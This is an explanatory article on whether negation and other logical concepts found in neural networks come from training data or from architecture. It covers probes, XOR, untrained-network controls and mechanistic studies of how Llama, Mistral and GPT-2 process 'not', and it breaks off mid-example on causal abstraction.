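# Whether negation and other logical concepts found in neural networks are learned from data or come from the architecture

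## What it means for a concept in a network to be learned or built in

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the network's structure, and an automatic procedure fits the weights to data. Nobody writes a rule for the word "not" into a language model, the kind of network that predicts text and underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. But researchers who examine trained networks report patterns of internal activity that correspond to negation and other concepts of logic and quantity, including exclusive or (true when exactly one of two things is true), number, and downward monotonicity. A position in a sentence is downward monotone if a more specific term can validly replace a general one there. For example, "she didn't eat fruit" entails "she didn't eat apples".

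Once researchers find such a pattern, they still have to ask where it came from. It may have come from the training data, the network's structure, the weights it started with, or even the method the researchers used to look for it. Cognitive scientists have long asked the same thing about people when they debate how much knowledge is innate. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a term that applies to both debates, "inductive bias", which means anything other than the training data that influences which solution a network arrives at. Architectural bias is the part of it that comes from the network's structure.

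### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers (a vector) for each one. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors step by step. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, produces 4,096 activations for each token at every layer, so one activation vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

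Most language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes a transformer layer as two blocks that write to a shared running total, the residual stream. The attention block moves information between token positions, for instance from "not" to the end of the sentence. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately and passes its numbers through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Leaving aside some rescaling, the total after a layer equals the total before it plus the outputs of the two blocks.

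Training starts from initial weights, which are usually random. The training procedure feeds in examples, measures the error of the output, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rule, or optimizer, determines the exact change. An untrained network has the full architecture, but its weights still have their initial values.

To find out what the activations contain, a researcher can fit a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of the input from an activation vector *h*. A linear probe computes a score *w · h + b*, where *w* is a direction in activation space and *b* a constant, and predicts that the input has the property when the score is positive. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the network represents the property, in the sense that an observer can read it off the activations, and the property counts as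 a feature. Barez and colleagues define "feature" more strictly. They also require that changing the activation pattern changes the network's behaviour, because a network can carry information that no later layer uses. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which the researcher alters an activation, for example by replacing part of it with the same part from a run on a different sentence, and records any change in the output.

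### Three things called "representing negation"

A claim that a network "represents negation" may mean that it detects the word "not". It may also mean that for every feature the network has, such as "this sentence is about France", it also has the complement. Or it may mean that the network applies negation by computing the meaning of "not" combined with arbitrary content. In practice, one of these can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

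The gap between detecting a negation and applying it is most visible in the models' answers. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) put pairs of questions to eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, once plain and once with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" inserted. Among questions that a model had first answered correctly, it repeated the same answer under negation in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, so that "What is not the capital of Spain?" could yield "Madrid". Yet inside Gemma 3-12B, Google's open model, inserting the negation shifts the activation at the last token in much the same direction whatever the question is about, with an average cosine similarity to the mean shift of 0.853, where 1 would mean an identical direction. Subtracting that shared direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of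 cases, so later layers do use it. This internal analysis included only prompts on which the model had handled the negation properly, so it does not show that the signal was equally strong in the failures. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models with public weights, which contain components that process negation correctly even where the final answer is wrong.

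### The complement is free

Suppose a linear probe detects some property A from a network's activations, with a positive score for A and a negative score for its absence. Multiplying the probe's weights *w* and bias *b* by −1 flips the sign of every score, which gives a probe that detects not-A from the same activations with the same accuracy. If the first probe outputs a probability *p*, the second outputs 1 − *p*.

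This argument does not depend on training. It holds for a language model, an untrained network, or a table of random numbers from which A happens to be readable. Finding that a network "has a representation of not-A" is therefore just finding A again, and does not show whether the network learned a concept of negation.

Some statements are neither true nor false, so falsehood is not the exact complement of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted probes with more than two classes and compared the direction for "is true" with the direction for "is false". Perfect opposites would lie on a single axis, but these two directions spanned close to two dimensions (an effective rank of 1.93 for the better probe). This finding shows that a network can represent falsehood separately from truth. Flipping the probe for "is true" still produces a probe, but it detects "not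 true", which includes statements that are neither true nor false.

### Applying "not" to a fact is an exclusive or

Matters are different when the negation has to combine with content. Whether a simple sentence is true depends on two things, the underlying fact and the presence of "not":

| Underlying claim | "Not" present? | Sentence | Sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | no | Paris is in France | yes |
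| true | yes | Paris is not in France | no |
| false | no | Paris is in Japan | no |
| false | yes | Paris is not in Japan | yes |

The last column is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two, so it is "yes" when either the claim is true or "not" is present, but not both.

Unlike the complement, XOR is not automatically available once a network represents its inputs. Suppose the activation is the sum of two contributions, one along a direction for the fact and one along a direction for the presence of "not". Then any linear probe's scores for the first and fourth rows add up to the same number as its scores for the second and third. A probe for truth would have to give the first and fourth rows positive scores and the other two negative scores, so the first sum would be positive and the second negative. No such probe can therefore exist, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four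 rows right. For truth to be linearly readable, the activation must also contain a component that depends on the combination of the two inputs, which only a nonlinear step can produce.

Trained language models contain directions for truth and for its interaction with negation. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) write truth as τ = +1 or −1 and polarity as *p* = +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. They approximate each activation as the average for its dataset, plus τ times a general truth direction, plus τ*p* times a second direction that they call polarity-sensitive. The product τ*p* equals the truth of an affirmative sentence and the reverse of the truth of a negated one. In both cases this is the truth of the underlying claim, so the second direction corresponds to the first column of the table. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) estimates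 both directions from the average difference between true and false sentences, calculated once for affirmative sentences and once for negated ones. Adding the two results gives the general direction, and subtracting the second from the first gives the polarity-sensitive one. In Llama-2, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found all three columns of the table (the claim, the "not" and the truth of the sentence) as mutually orthogonal directions.

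The general truth direction and the polarity-sensitive direction do not appear at the same depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a probe on affirmative sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on negated ones. A score of 1 means that the probe ranks every true sentence above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfect reversal. From layer 4 the probe was almost perfect on affirmative sentences, but between layers 4 and 10 it scored about 0 on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes may pick up surface features, but a probe that read the truth of the underlying claim and ignored the "not" would also produce a perfect reversal. By the middle layers the probe transferred well to negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction also lost its lead over these layers. At layer 7 it accounted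 for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, against 0.1 for the general direction, and at layer 12 both accounted for about 0.33.

So the model has to compute the XOR, and it does so over several layers. These measurements don't show whether the ability was learned or came from the architecture, because they were all made on trained networks. Random weights followed by a nonlinearity also mix their inputs, and might produce a usable XOR component by chance. One way to check is to shuffle the weights of a trained model, which erases what it learned.

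### Six possible sources and their controls

A feature that a researcher reads from a trained network can owe its presence to any of the following, or to several at once.

| Source | How it could produce the feature | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples reward drawing the distinction | Train a new network on text without the relevant sentences (filtered corpus training) |
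| Architecture | The structure yields or favours the feature under many settings of the weights | Hold the data fixed and change the architecture; also test untrained networks |
| Initial weights | The starting point already contains the feature or lies close to it | Hold the data and architecture fixed and change the start |
| Learning rule | The optimizer steers towards some solutions among the many that fit | Hold the start and data fixed and change the optimizer |
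| Input encoding | The same token always gets the same vector, so its identity survives | Probe the input vectors directly, or encode the input differently |
| Analyst's tool | The probe or dictionary builds the feature itself | Run the tool on random labels, or leave parts of the tool untrained |

The input encoding is the source most easily overlooked. The token "not" enters the network as the same vector every time, so even random weights will pass on something distinctive when it is present, and a detector for "not" in an untrained network would not be surprising. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found this effect when it searched for readable features in three language models with random weights. In Qwen 3.5-4B, for example, randomizing the weights lowered the average score from 0.801 to 0.608, where 0.5 is chance. The rest of the score above chance came from similarities between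 input vectors that survived the random layers.

An untrained network has the same architecture and input encoding as the trained one, so finding a concept in it doesn't show which of the two the concept comes from. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a transformer that designs molecules, using probes for chemical properties fitted on 32,054 molecules. On drug-likeness, the trained network scored 0.586 and an untrained copy scored 0.581. On molecular size and weight, the untrained copy did slightly better. High probe scores here are therefore no evidence that the network learned any chemistry. A further probe, on the input alone, would be needed to determine whether the scores come from the layers or from the description of the atoms in the input.

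Separating the effects of the architecture from those of the learning rule is harder, because people normally need a learning rule to get a working network. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) instead drew random weights repeatedly and kept only the networks that classified every training image correctly. This is feasible only for tiny problems, such as one with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. On that problem, the randomly drawn networks classified about 83 per cent of new images correctly, while networks trained in the standard way, by stochastic gradient descent from suitably scaled initial weights, reached 96.3 per cent. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones and left the randomly drawn ones mostly unaffected, so the benefit came from the learning rule. Greater depth hurt both kinds alike, which points to the architecture.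 When the initial weights were drawn from too wide a range, the trained networks reached only 83.6 per cent, and almost all the advantage of training disappeared.

Different optimizers also produce different representations. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, from identical initial weights. With the same data and architecture, the optimizer Shampoo, which takes into account how weights affect one another, produced representations that occupied fewer dimensions than those from two common alternatives. This is a small demonstration in what is mainly a position paper, but it shows that a property of a network's representations that doesn't come from the data need not come from the architecture.

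The simplest way to control for the initial weights is to repeat the training from several random starts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that large models from different starts, and sometimes with different architectures or data, tend to learn similar representations. If that is right, it limits how much any one start or architecture can explain, though the paper also notes that researchers have not agreed on a single measure of similarity.

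A probe needs its own control, because a flexible enough probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. Subtracting its accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one gives the probe's selectivity. Since selectivity only checks the probe, finding out whether the network learned anything requires a comparison with random features. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that even random features carry a significant amount of decodable information.

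The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports on dictionaries in which one part stayed frozen during training. On a test of how well automatic descriptions fit the items, these dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On probing with a single item, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. The frozen dictionaries did markedly worse only when researchers used them to control a known mechanism inside the model, so readability alone was a poor test of whether a dictionary had found anything.

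### Strong and weak architectural bias

"Built in" has a strong and a weak sense. Under a strong architectural bias, the network's structure produces the concept from almost any random weights, without training. Under a weak one, the concept is absent at the start, but the architecture makes it easier or harder to learn, or in the extreme case impossible. XOR is the textbook example of the extreme case, because a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot compute it, however much data it receives. This limit follows from the sum of rows above, and Minsky and Papert made it famous in 1969.

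Tests on untrained networks provide evidence only about the strong reading. *The Signs Were Always There* searched models with random weights for 175 features. None passed the threshold in Qwen or Gemma, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. This is evidence against a strong bias for those features, though it comes from only one random draw per model. It doesn't show whether a transformer learns them more readily than another kind of network would.

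A small change to an architecture can help a network learn one kind of data more readily than another, even though the architecture contains none of that data. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the nonlinear functions in a small transformer. They let the shape of these functions adapt to one dataset, froze the shape, and trained new models from scratch. Only 128 numbers carried over. The new models almost always beat the standard design on that dataset, but shapes tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard on ordinary text. When they scrambled the order of the tokens during tuning, which keeps word frequencies but destroys structure, the resulting functions worked very poorly. The models were small, at 40 to 120 million parameters, and the scores measure prediction rather than whether the models learned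 any particular concept.

The 128 numbers also show that something can be both learned and biased. They came from data, and they are part of the architecture for every model trained afterwards. A single feature can be both, too. It is learned if it is missing from the untrained network and appears with training, and it is also biased if one architecture learns it from fewer examples than another given the same data.

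Bencomo and colleagues measured how architecture and initial weights affect the learning of logical rules. Their networks had to infer a rule such as "feature 1 is absent and feature 3 is present" from a few labelled objects. With random initial weights and five examples, accuracy ranged from 0.635 to 0.734, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were presented as images or as strings of bits. After meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks to find a good starting point, accuracy rose to between 0.823 and 0.858, and much of the difference between architectures disappeared. They conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, but their method also tuned the size and direction of each learning step, so the initial weights may not explain all of the improvement. A large gap between architectures also remained in a task of recognising handwritten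 characters from five examples each. After meta-learning, a convolutional network, whose structure suits images, reached 0.949, while an LSTM, which reads its input in sequence, reached 0.260.

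## How Llama and Mistral models process the word "not"

A language model can't correctly continue the text "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by adding up the separate effects of its words. "Amphibian" alone would promote words such as "frog", and "not" alone wouldn't favor any particular word because it can come before anything. Zhou and colleagues consider two ways the model could combine the two words. Under suppression, it promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. Under construction, it first forms a representation of "not an amphibian" as a unit, which then promotes words such as "dog" or "mammal".

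Earlier research gave some support to both suppression and the construction of a negated meaning. Studies of transformers had found attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) that lower the probability of the tokens they attend to, which favours suppression. Some neuroscientists argue that people explicitly construct a negated meaning. The difference matters for whether negation is learned, because random weights could carry a trace of the word "not" from one position to another but could hardly turn "not a gas" into "solid", which takes knowledge of the world. If a model constructs such meanings, their content must come from training, and only the operation that combines "not" with a concept could be built into the architecture.

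### Accuracy and sensitivity

The negated prompts follow the pattern "X that is not Y is Z". Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions by hand, used GPT-4 to expand the set to 162, and phrased each question in four ways, which gave 648 entries. Each entry pairs a negated prompt with a positive one that replaces "not" with "indeed", and each prompt has its own one-token answer. For example, the answer to "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" is "frog", and the answer to the version with "not" is "dog". The researchers tested six base models with about 7 billion weights each. Base models have not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the results reflect learning from text alone.

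Before a model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer has a higher logit than the wrong one. Sensitivity is the share of entries in which replacing "indeed" with "not" moves the logits in the right direction, whether or not the right answer ends up ahead. Some invented numbers show how the two can come apart:

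| Prompt | Logit of "frog" | Logit of "dog" | "Dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 7 | 6 | −1 |

This model gets the positive prompt right but the negated prompt wrong, since "frog" still scores higher. The entry counts as sensitive because the difference has risen from −5 to −1. A rise to only −4.99 would also count, because sensitivity does not depend on the size of the change.

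The six models showed this combination on a large scale. The last column below is a calculation, explained underneath. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, negated | Accuracy, positive | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy if the model ignored "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 91.8 | 95.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 3.5 |
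| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 3.7 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 3.7 |

Llama-3.1's accuracy of 50.5 per cent on negated prompts shows that "not" often changes its answer, even though guessing between two answers would give about the same score. A model that treated "not" and "indeed" alike would rank the same answer first on both prompts of a pair, so it would get exactly one of them right. Its accuracy on negated prompts would then be 100 per cent minus its accuracy on positive ones. For Llama-3.1 that would be 4.8 per cent, so changing a single word must have reversed the ranking in at least 45.7 per cent of entries. Negation has a large effect in these models, but in about half the cases it isn't large enough to change which answer ranks first.

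The high sensitivity also means that the effect of "not" very probably depends on Y. If "not" added a fixed amount to each token's logit whatever came next, it would favour "dog" over "frog" both after "not an amphibian" and after "not a mammal", where "frog" is the right answer. It would be hard to reach 95 per cent that way on questions about animals, materials, cities and operating systems, unless the list of answers happened to be lopsided. The dependence on Y could still be crude, because sensitivity would be just as high if "not" only weakened the link between "amphibian" and "frog". Part of the shift may even come from "indeed", which could strengthen the link on the positive side. Separating the two effects would require a third prompt with neither word.

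### From "not" to an answer, layer by layer

Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers, process the word "not". They used a different method for each step of the computation, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of Y. To show this, the researchers collected the activations at the last token of Y, for example "amphibian", from the positive and negated prompts. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept two of them. They then used a linear classifier to find the direction in that plane that best separates negated from positive prompts. By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfect on prompts that were not used to train it.

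This result shows that an observer can tell from the activation at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it. It doesn't show that the model has combined this information with Y, or that later layers use it. Zhou and colleagues think the activation at this stage may be little more than the sum of a vector for "not" and a vector for Y. An untrained network might well pass the same test, because even random weights preserve some trace of the input vectors.

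The researchers intervened on attention at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token, to find out which layers pass the information on to that position. Their first method, attention sinking, restricts attention from that position to the first token and the current one, so the layer can't bring in anything from the rest of the sentence. These two tokens already receive between 64 and 80 per cent of the last position's attention, so the restriction is fairly mild. In Llama, sinking a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Sinking layers around 17 raised it, and sinking much later layers made little difference.

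A drop like the one at layer 14 shows that the answer depends on what attention brings in there, but sinking cuts off "animal" and "amphibian" along with the negation. Path patching is more selective. The researchers ran the model on the positive prompt, pasted the attention outputs of a few layers into a run on the matching negated prompt, and counted how often the model's preference flipped from "dog" to "frog". Both prompts have the same topic, so a flip has to do with polarity. But patching doesn't show whether the flip occurs because negated content was removed or because positive content was added. Both methods pointed to the middle layers in both models, so the location is fairly certain.

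Neither intervention shows what the middle layers output, so the researchers used LogitLens, which applies the model's final matrix, normally used to turn activations into logits, to an intermediate output. This shows which tokens the output would promote or demote if it were not processed further. When Y was "gas", the attention output promoted "solid". For "in Asia" it promoted "America", and for "located near the ocean" it promoted "inland". The researchers recorded the top ten tokens for each of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, mark those related to "not Y". It marked at least one in more than 80 per cent of examples. It found tokens related to Y itself, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe", among the most demoted tokens in only a little over 30 per cent. Both counts peaked at layer 14. From the difference between the two percentages, Zhou and colleagues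 conclude that the models use both mechanisms and rely more on construction.

The count of 80 per cent is generous, because nine layers with ten tokens each give 90 chances to find a match, and the judging model was given the negated phrase to look for. Its instructions include a worked example that counts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable" because it could relate to not decomposing. Zhou and colleagues give no matching rate for the positive prompts, which would show how often "solid" appears for "gas" without negation. That rate may not be low, since opposites and alternatives occur together in ordinary text. However, LogitLens can miss information in a form that only later layers can turn into words.

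In the last step, MLP blocks, mostly between layers 17 and 25, turn the delivered representation into an answer. The researchers measured how much each block raised the right answer relative to the wrong one, then subtracted the same measure from a run on the positive prompt or with attention sunk. They used sparse autoencoders to break up the output of the most important blocks. For "not gases at room temperature", they found a latent in layer 22 that promotes "metal" and "silver". For operating systems that are not open source, they found one in layer 21 that promotes "Windows" and ".exe".

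These latents are the weakest part of the account. The researchers examined about 50 latents for each of about 20 prompts and could interpret only 13, spread over 8 prompts. For the other prompts, either the latents made no sense or the effect came from the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. A latent that promotes "Windows" is presumably active in many texts about Windows, so it shows where the model produces the answer, not how it negated anything. Sparse autoencoders can also produce interpretable latents from transformers with random weights.

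A latent is more informative if changing it changes whether the model treats a sentence as negated. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, using models that were translating short sentences. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, they found a single latent in layer 13 that is active on words inside a negated context. Adding its direction to the activations made the translation of an affirmative English sentence negative in 83.8 per cent of cases, and subtracting it removed a negation in 91.0 per cent. A comparable latent in layer 4 of the smaller Gemma-3-4B mostly responds to the negation word itself. The Llama result is consistent with a model that has spread the effect of "not" to the words it applies to by layers 13 and 14. But it doesn't show that the model has computed what "not Y" means, since translation only requires representing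 that a negation belongs there.

### Why the models still get it wrong

If the middle layers handle negation, the errors must arise later. Zhou and colleagues trace them to "shortcut attention" in later layers, which brings in words associated with Y regardless of "not". When they sank all attention from layer 17 onwards, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. Mistral's rose from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent, and the other four models reached between 64 and 69 per cent. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they scored it on, so the gains are somewhat overstated. Late shortcuts also can't explain the answers that were still wrong, about a third of the total.

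Yoon and colleagues offer another explanation, based mainly on Gemma 3-12B. They too found that negation affects other words before it reaches the end of the prompt. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, which examined Gemma-3 and Qwen3, likewise found that the models merge negation into the relation a question asks about rather than applying it at the end. In Yoon and colleagues' account of "What is not the capital of Spain?", negation first affects the words "the capital of", which pass the effect on in the middle layers. Some attention heads then attend less to "Spain", so they retrieve less support for "Madrid". In one such head, the share of attention on the words that identify the answer fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent when the model avoided the original answer, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent when it repeated that answer. On this account, the correction still occurs when the model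 fails, but it is too weak to change the answer.

This also casts doubt on how Zhou and colleagues weighed suppression against construction. A head that stops retrieving "Madrid" no longer pushes it up the LogitLens list, but doesn't push it to the bottom either. A count of demoted tokens would miss this suppression, so the 30 per cent figure may be too low. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different models and prompts. Still, the finding that construction dominates depends on a method that detects promotion more easily than its absence.

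Construction may also be less sophisticated than it seems. Yoon and colleagues found MLP neurons that promote particular alternatives, but within a category these neurons tend to favour similar candidates whatever the original answer was. The model seems to have a default answer to questions about what is not a capital, and it doesn't reliably avoid that answer when the question rules it out. On questions outside the set later used for training, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 53.2 per cent of cases when its default differed from the original answer, and in 34.2 per cent when the two were the same. A true representation of "anything but Y" would exclude Y even when Y was the default. It is therefore unclear whether "America" after "not in Asia" in the earlier examples is computed from "Asia" or is the continent the model would suggest anyway. Testing a prompt with "not in America" would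 help to decide.

Instructions of the form "do not mention X" produce a similar conflict between suppressing and amplifying a word. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, switched off attention heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20 of them accounted for at least 80 per cent of the tendency to produce the forbidden word. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17. But avoiding a word is a different task from negating a statement, as Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) point out in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. In their study of avoidance in Llama-3.1-8B, the head whose attention to the forbidden concept rose most was in layer 14. The layer where "not Y" seems to form is therefore involved in other tasks too, and its importance for negation doesn't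 make it a negation module.

### Individual heads in GPT-2 Small

A finer-grained study exists for a much smaller and older model. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for the individual attention heads that handle negation in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates about capitals, likes, jobs, abilities and so on. For each pair they computed a negation effect score,

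score = log P(target word | affirmative beginning) − log P(target word | negated beginning).

They stored the output of each head on the affirmative beginning, pasted it into the model's run on the negated beginning, and recorded the change in the score. The largest changes came from layers 4 to 6, especially from head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. They chose the heads on 938 sentence pairs about abilities and then tested them on 402 others. Switching the heads off raised the average score, and pasting in their affirmative outputs raised it further. Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

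Al Mofael and colleagues treat a positive score as a failure to process negation, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. If GPT-2 gives "France" a probability of 0.5 after "Paris is the capital of" and 0.1 after "Paris is not the capital of", the score is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. The score is positive even though the model correctly gave "France" a lower probability after "not". Their convention would be correct only if the target word made the negated sentence true and the affirmative one false, but they describe the pairs as a standard affirmative statement and its opposite. The 100 per cent failure rate they report for capitals, if the pairs are read in the ordinary way, means that "not" lowered the probability of the target word every time.

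The same problem affects the interventions. They alter only the run on the negated beginning, so a higher score means that the target word became less likely after "not". Switching off the heads therefore strengthened the effect of negation, although the study concludes that this weakened it. The comparison with random heads shows that the heads matter for these sentences, but the results don't establish that they carry out negation. On an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, the effect nearly vanished and changed direction. The average score went from 0.762 to 0.755 with the heads off, and to 0.764 with the affirmative outputs pasted in.

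The heads sit at a similar relative depth to the important layers in Llama, between a third and half of the way up, but little else suggests that they play the same part. In the Llama prompts, the phrase "not an amphibian" is complete before the model has to answer, so the model can build a representation of the whole phrase. In the GPT-2 sentences, the model has to predict the word that "not" applies to, such as "jump" in "cannot jump", so it has no finished "not Y" to represent at that point. Al Mofael and colleagues also didn't examine which words the heads promote. There may not be much to find in so small a model. Tariq, Cong and colleagues found in *DECODING LOGICAL NEGATION IN LARGE LANGUAGE MODELS* that GPT-2 Small was close to random on artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present. They tested Gemma-2-27B with made-up words, so that knowledge of the world couldn't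 help, and found latents in layer 10 that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike. They used these latents to reverse the model's treatment of negation. Both models are transformers, so the general design alone doesn't guarantee the ability, though they differ in both size and training data.

### What the training checkpoints show about origin

All these results describe fully trained models. Zhou and colleagues' only evidence of how the processing of negation changes during training comes from OLMo 2, whose developers released checkpoints, or versions saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply, then rose and levelled off. The researchers take the fall as a sign that shortcut attention could have formed early in training.

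A simpler process would produce the same fall. At the start of training, a model should favour neither "frog" nor "dog" after either prompt, so it should score about 50 per cent on both. Once it has learned that "amphibian" goes with "frog" but not yet how to handle "not", it will answer "frog" every time. Accuracy then rises on positive prompts and falls by the same amount on negated ones. The later rise would begin when "not" starts to change the model's answers. This process requires no special shortcut heads, only that the model learns the association before it learns how to handle "not". Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating the attention sinking on the early checkpoints to see whether it already helps.

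Zhou and colleagues also state that OLMo 2 is sensitive to negation from an early stage, but they give no sensitivity figures for individual checkpoints and don't mention an untrained one. The model may have started at about 50 per cent and learned quickly, reaching 97 within the first part of training. Or it may have been well above 50 per cent before training began, in which case some of the sensitivity must come from the architecture or the way the prompts enter the network. The first seems far more likely, since random weights contain no information about "dog" being the answer to favour. Checking this would require measuring several untrained networks, because the 648 entries are only 162 questions in four phrasings, and a single random network could stray some way from 50 per cent by chance.

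In an appendix to the study, the researchers kept the trained models but replaced the two answers of each entry with arbitrary tokens, repeating this 500 times. In all six models, the average shift in logits was larger for the real answers every time (*p* < 0.002). So "not" shifts the logits of relevant answers more than those of arbitrary tokens. The test doesn't show how untrained networks behave, because it used the trained weights throughout.

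An accuracy curve that starts at chance and rises during training would be good evidence against a strong architectural bias but not against a weak one. A test on an untrained network has the same limitation. The curve also doesn't show which sentences the model learned from, and a curve from a single training run can't separate the effect of the data from that of the initial weights. In this case, the curve measures only the model's answers. Nobody has yet tracked the individual steps, such as the copying of "not" to Y or the processing in layer 14, across checkpoints.

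The most suggestive evidence that negation is learned comes from comparing languages. Nguyen and colleagues computed a direction for negation in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese by taking the average difference between the activations for 150 negated sentences and their affirmative counterparts. Within each of six models, the directions for different languages had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82. The English direction also worked on the other languages. Across the six models and four languages, it added a negation in 48 to 100 per cent of translations and removed one in 77 to 99 per cent, while random directions typically had no effect. The English "not" and the Vietnamese "không" enter a network as different vectors that are unrelated before training, so a detector that only passed on the input vector would not carry over between languages. Some of the similarity could come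 from the extra word that a negated sentence usually contains, which shifts the positions of the words after it in any language. Repeating the measurement on untrained copies of the models would show how much.

Further training also changes how well a model handles negation. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that training existing models on a collection of text with more than 200 negation cues improved their results on five benchmarks. Cues inside words, such as the "un-" in "unhappy", helped much more than single words such as "not". Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to respond more strongly to negation when it was more confident of the original answer. On new questions from the same source, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1 to 96.6 per cent, and on five other sources from 46.9 to 85.0 per cent. The architecture stayed the same, so it doesn't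 make the high failure rate unavoidable. Neither experiment shows where the original ability came from, because both started with models already trained on a great deal of negated text.

Determining whether negation is learned from data or comes from the architecture would require training models on a corpus with the negated sentences removed, and comparing architectures. A control for the mechanism described in Llama and Mistral would take much less computation, because it only requires running the same 648 prompts through copies of both networks with random weights. If the classifier at layer 4 could still distinguish "not" from "indeed", the first step of the mechanism would need no learning. If sensitivity stayed near 50 per cent, the step that turns "not" into a different answer would have to come from training.

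## Interventions that find logical structure in untrained networks

Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy is straightforward for simple measurements, such as accuracy on a fixed list of prompts. It is harder when testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as "work out how two words are related, then reverse the result if 'not' is present". Researchers often test this by fitting a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Because they fit the map to examples, the map can learn part of the algorithm itself, and the test may then indicate logical structure in a network that has none.

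### One swap by hand

These tests are based on causal abstraction. The researcher proposes an alignment that assigns each of an algorithm's intermediate variables to some part of the network's activations. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies the activations assigned to a variable from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives a predicted output. If the network's output always matches the prediction, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two outputs match.

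Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "and". It takes two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes

*h₁* = 0.94*x₁* − 0.34*x₂*,
*h₂* = 0.34*x₁* + 0.94*x₂*,
output = *h₁* + *h₂* − 1.8,

with a positive output meaning "true". The network answers all four possible inputs correctly. The algorithm to test stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then combines them. Suppose that the first variable is aligned with *h₁*. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. Copying the first variable from source to base turns the base into (true, true), so the algorithm predicts "true".

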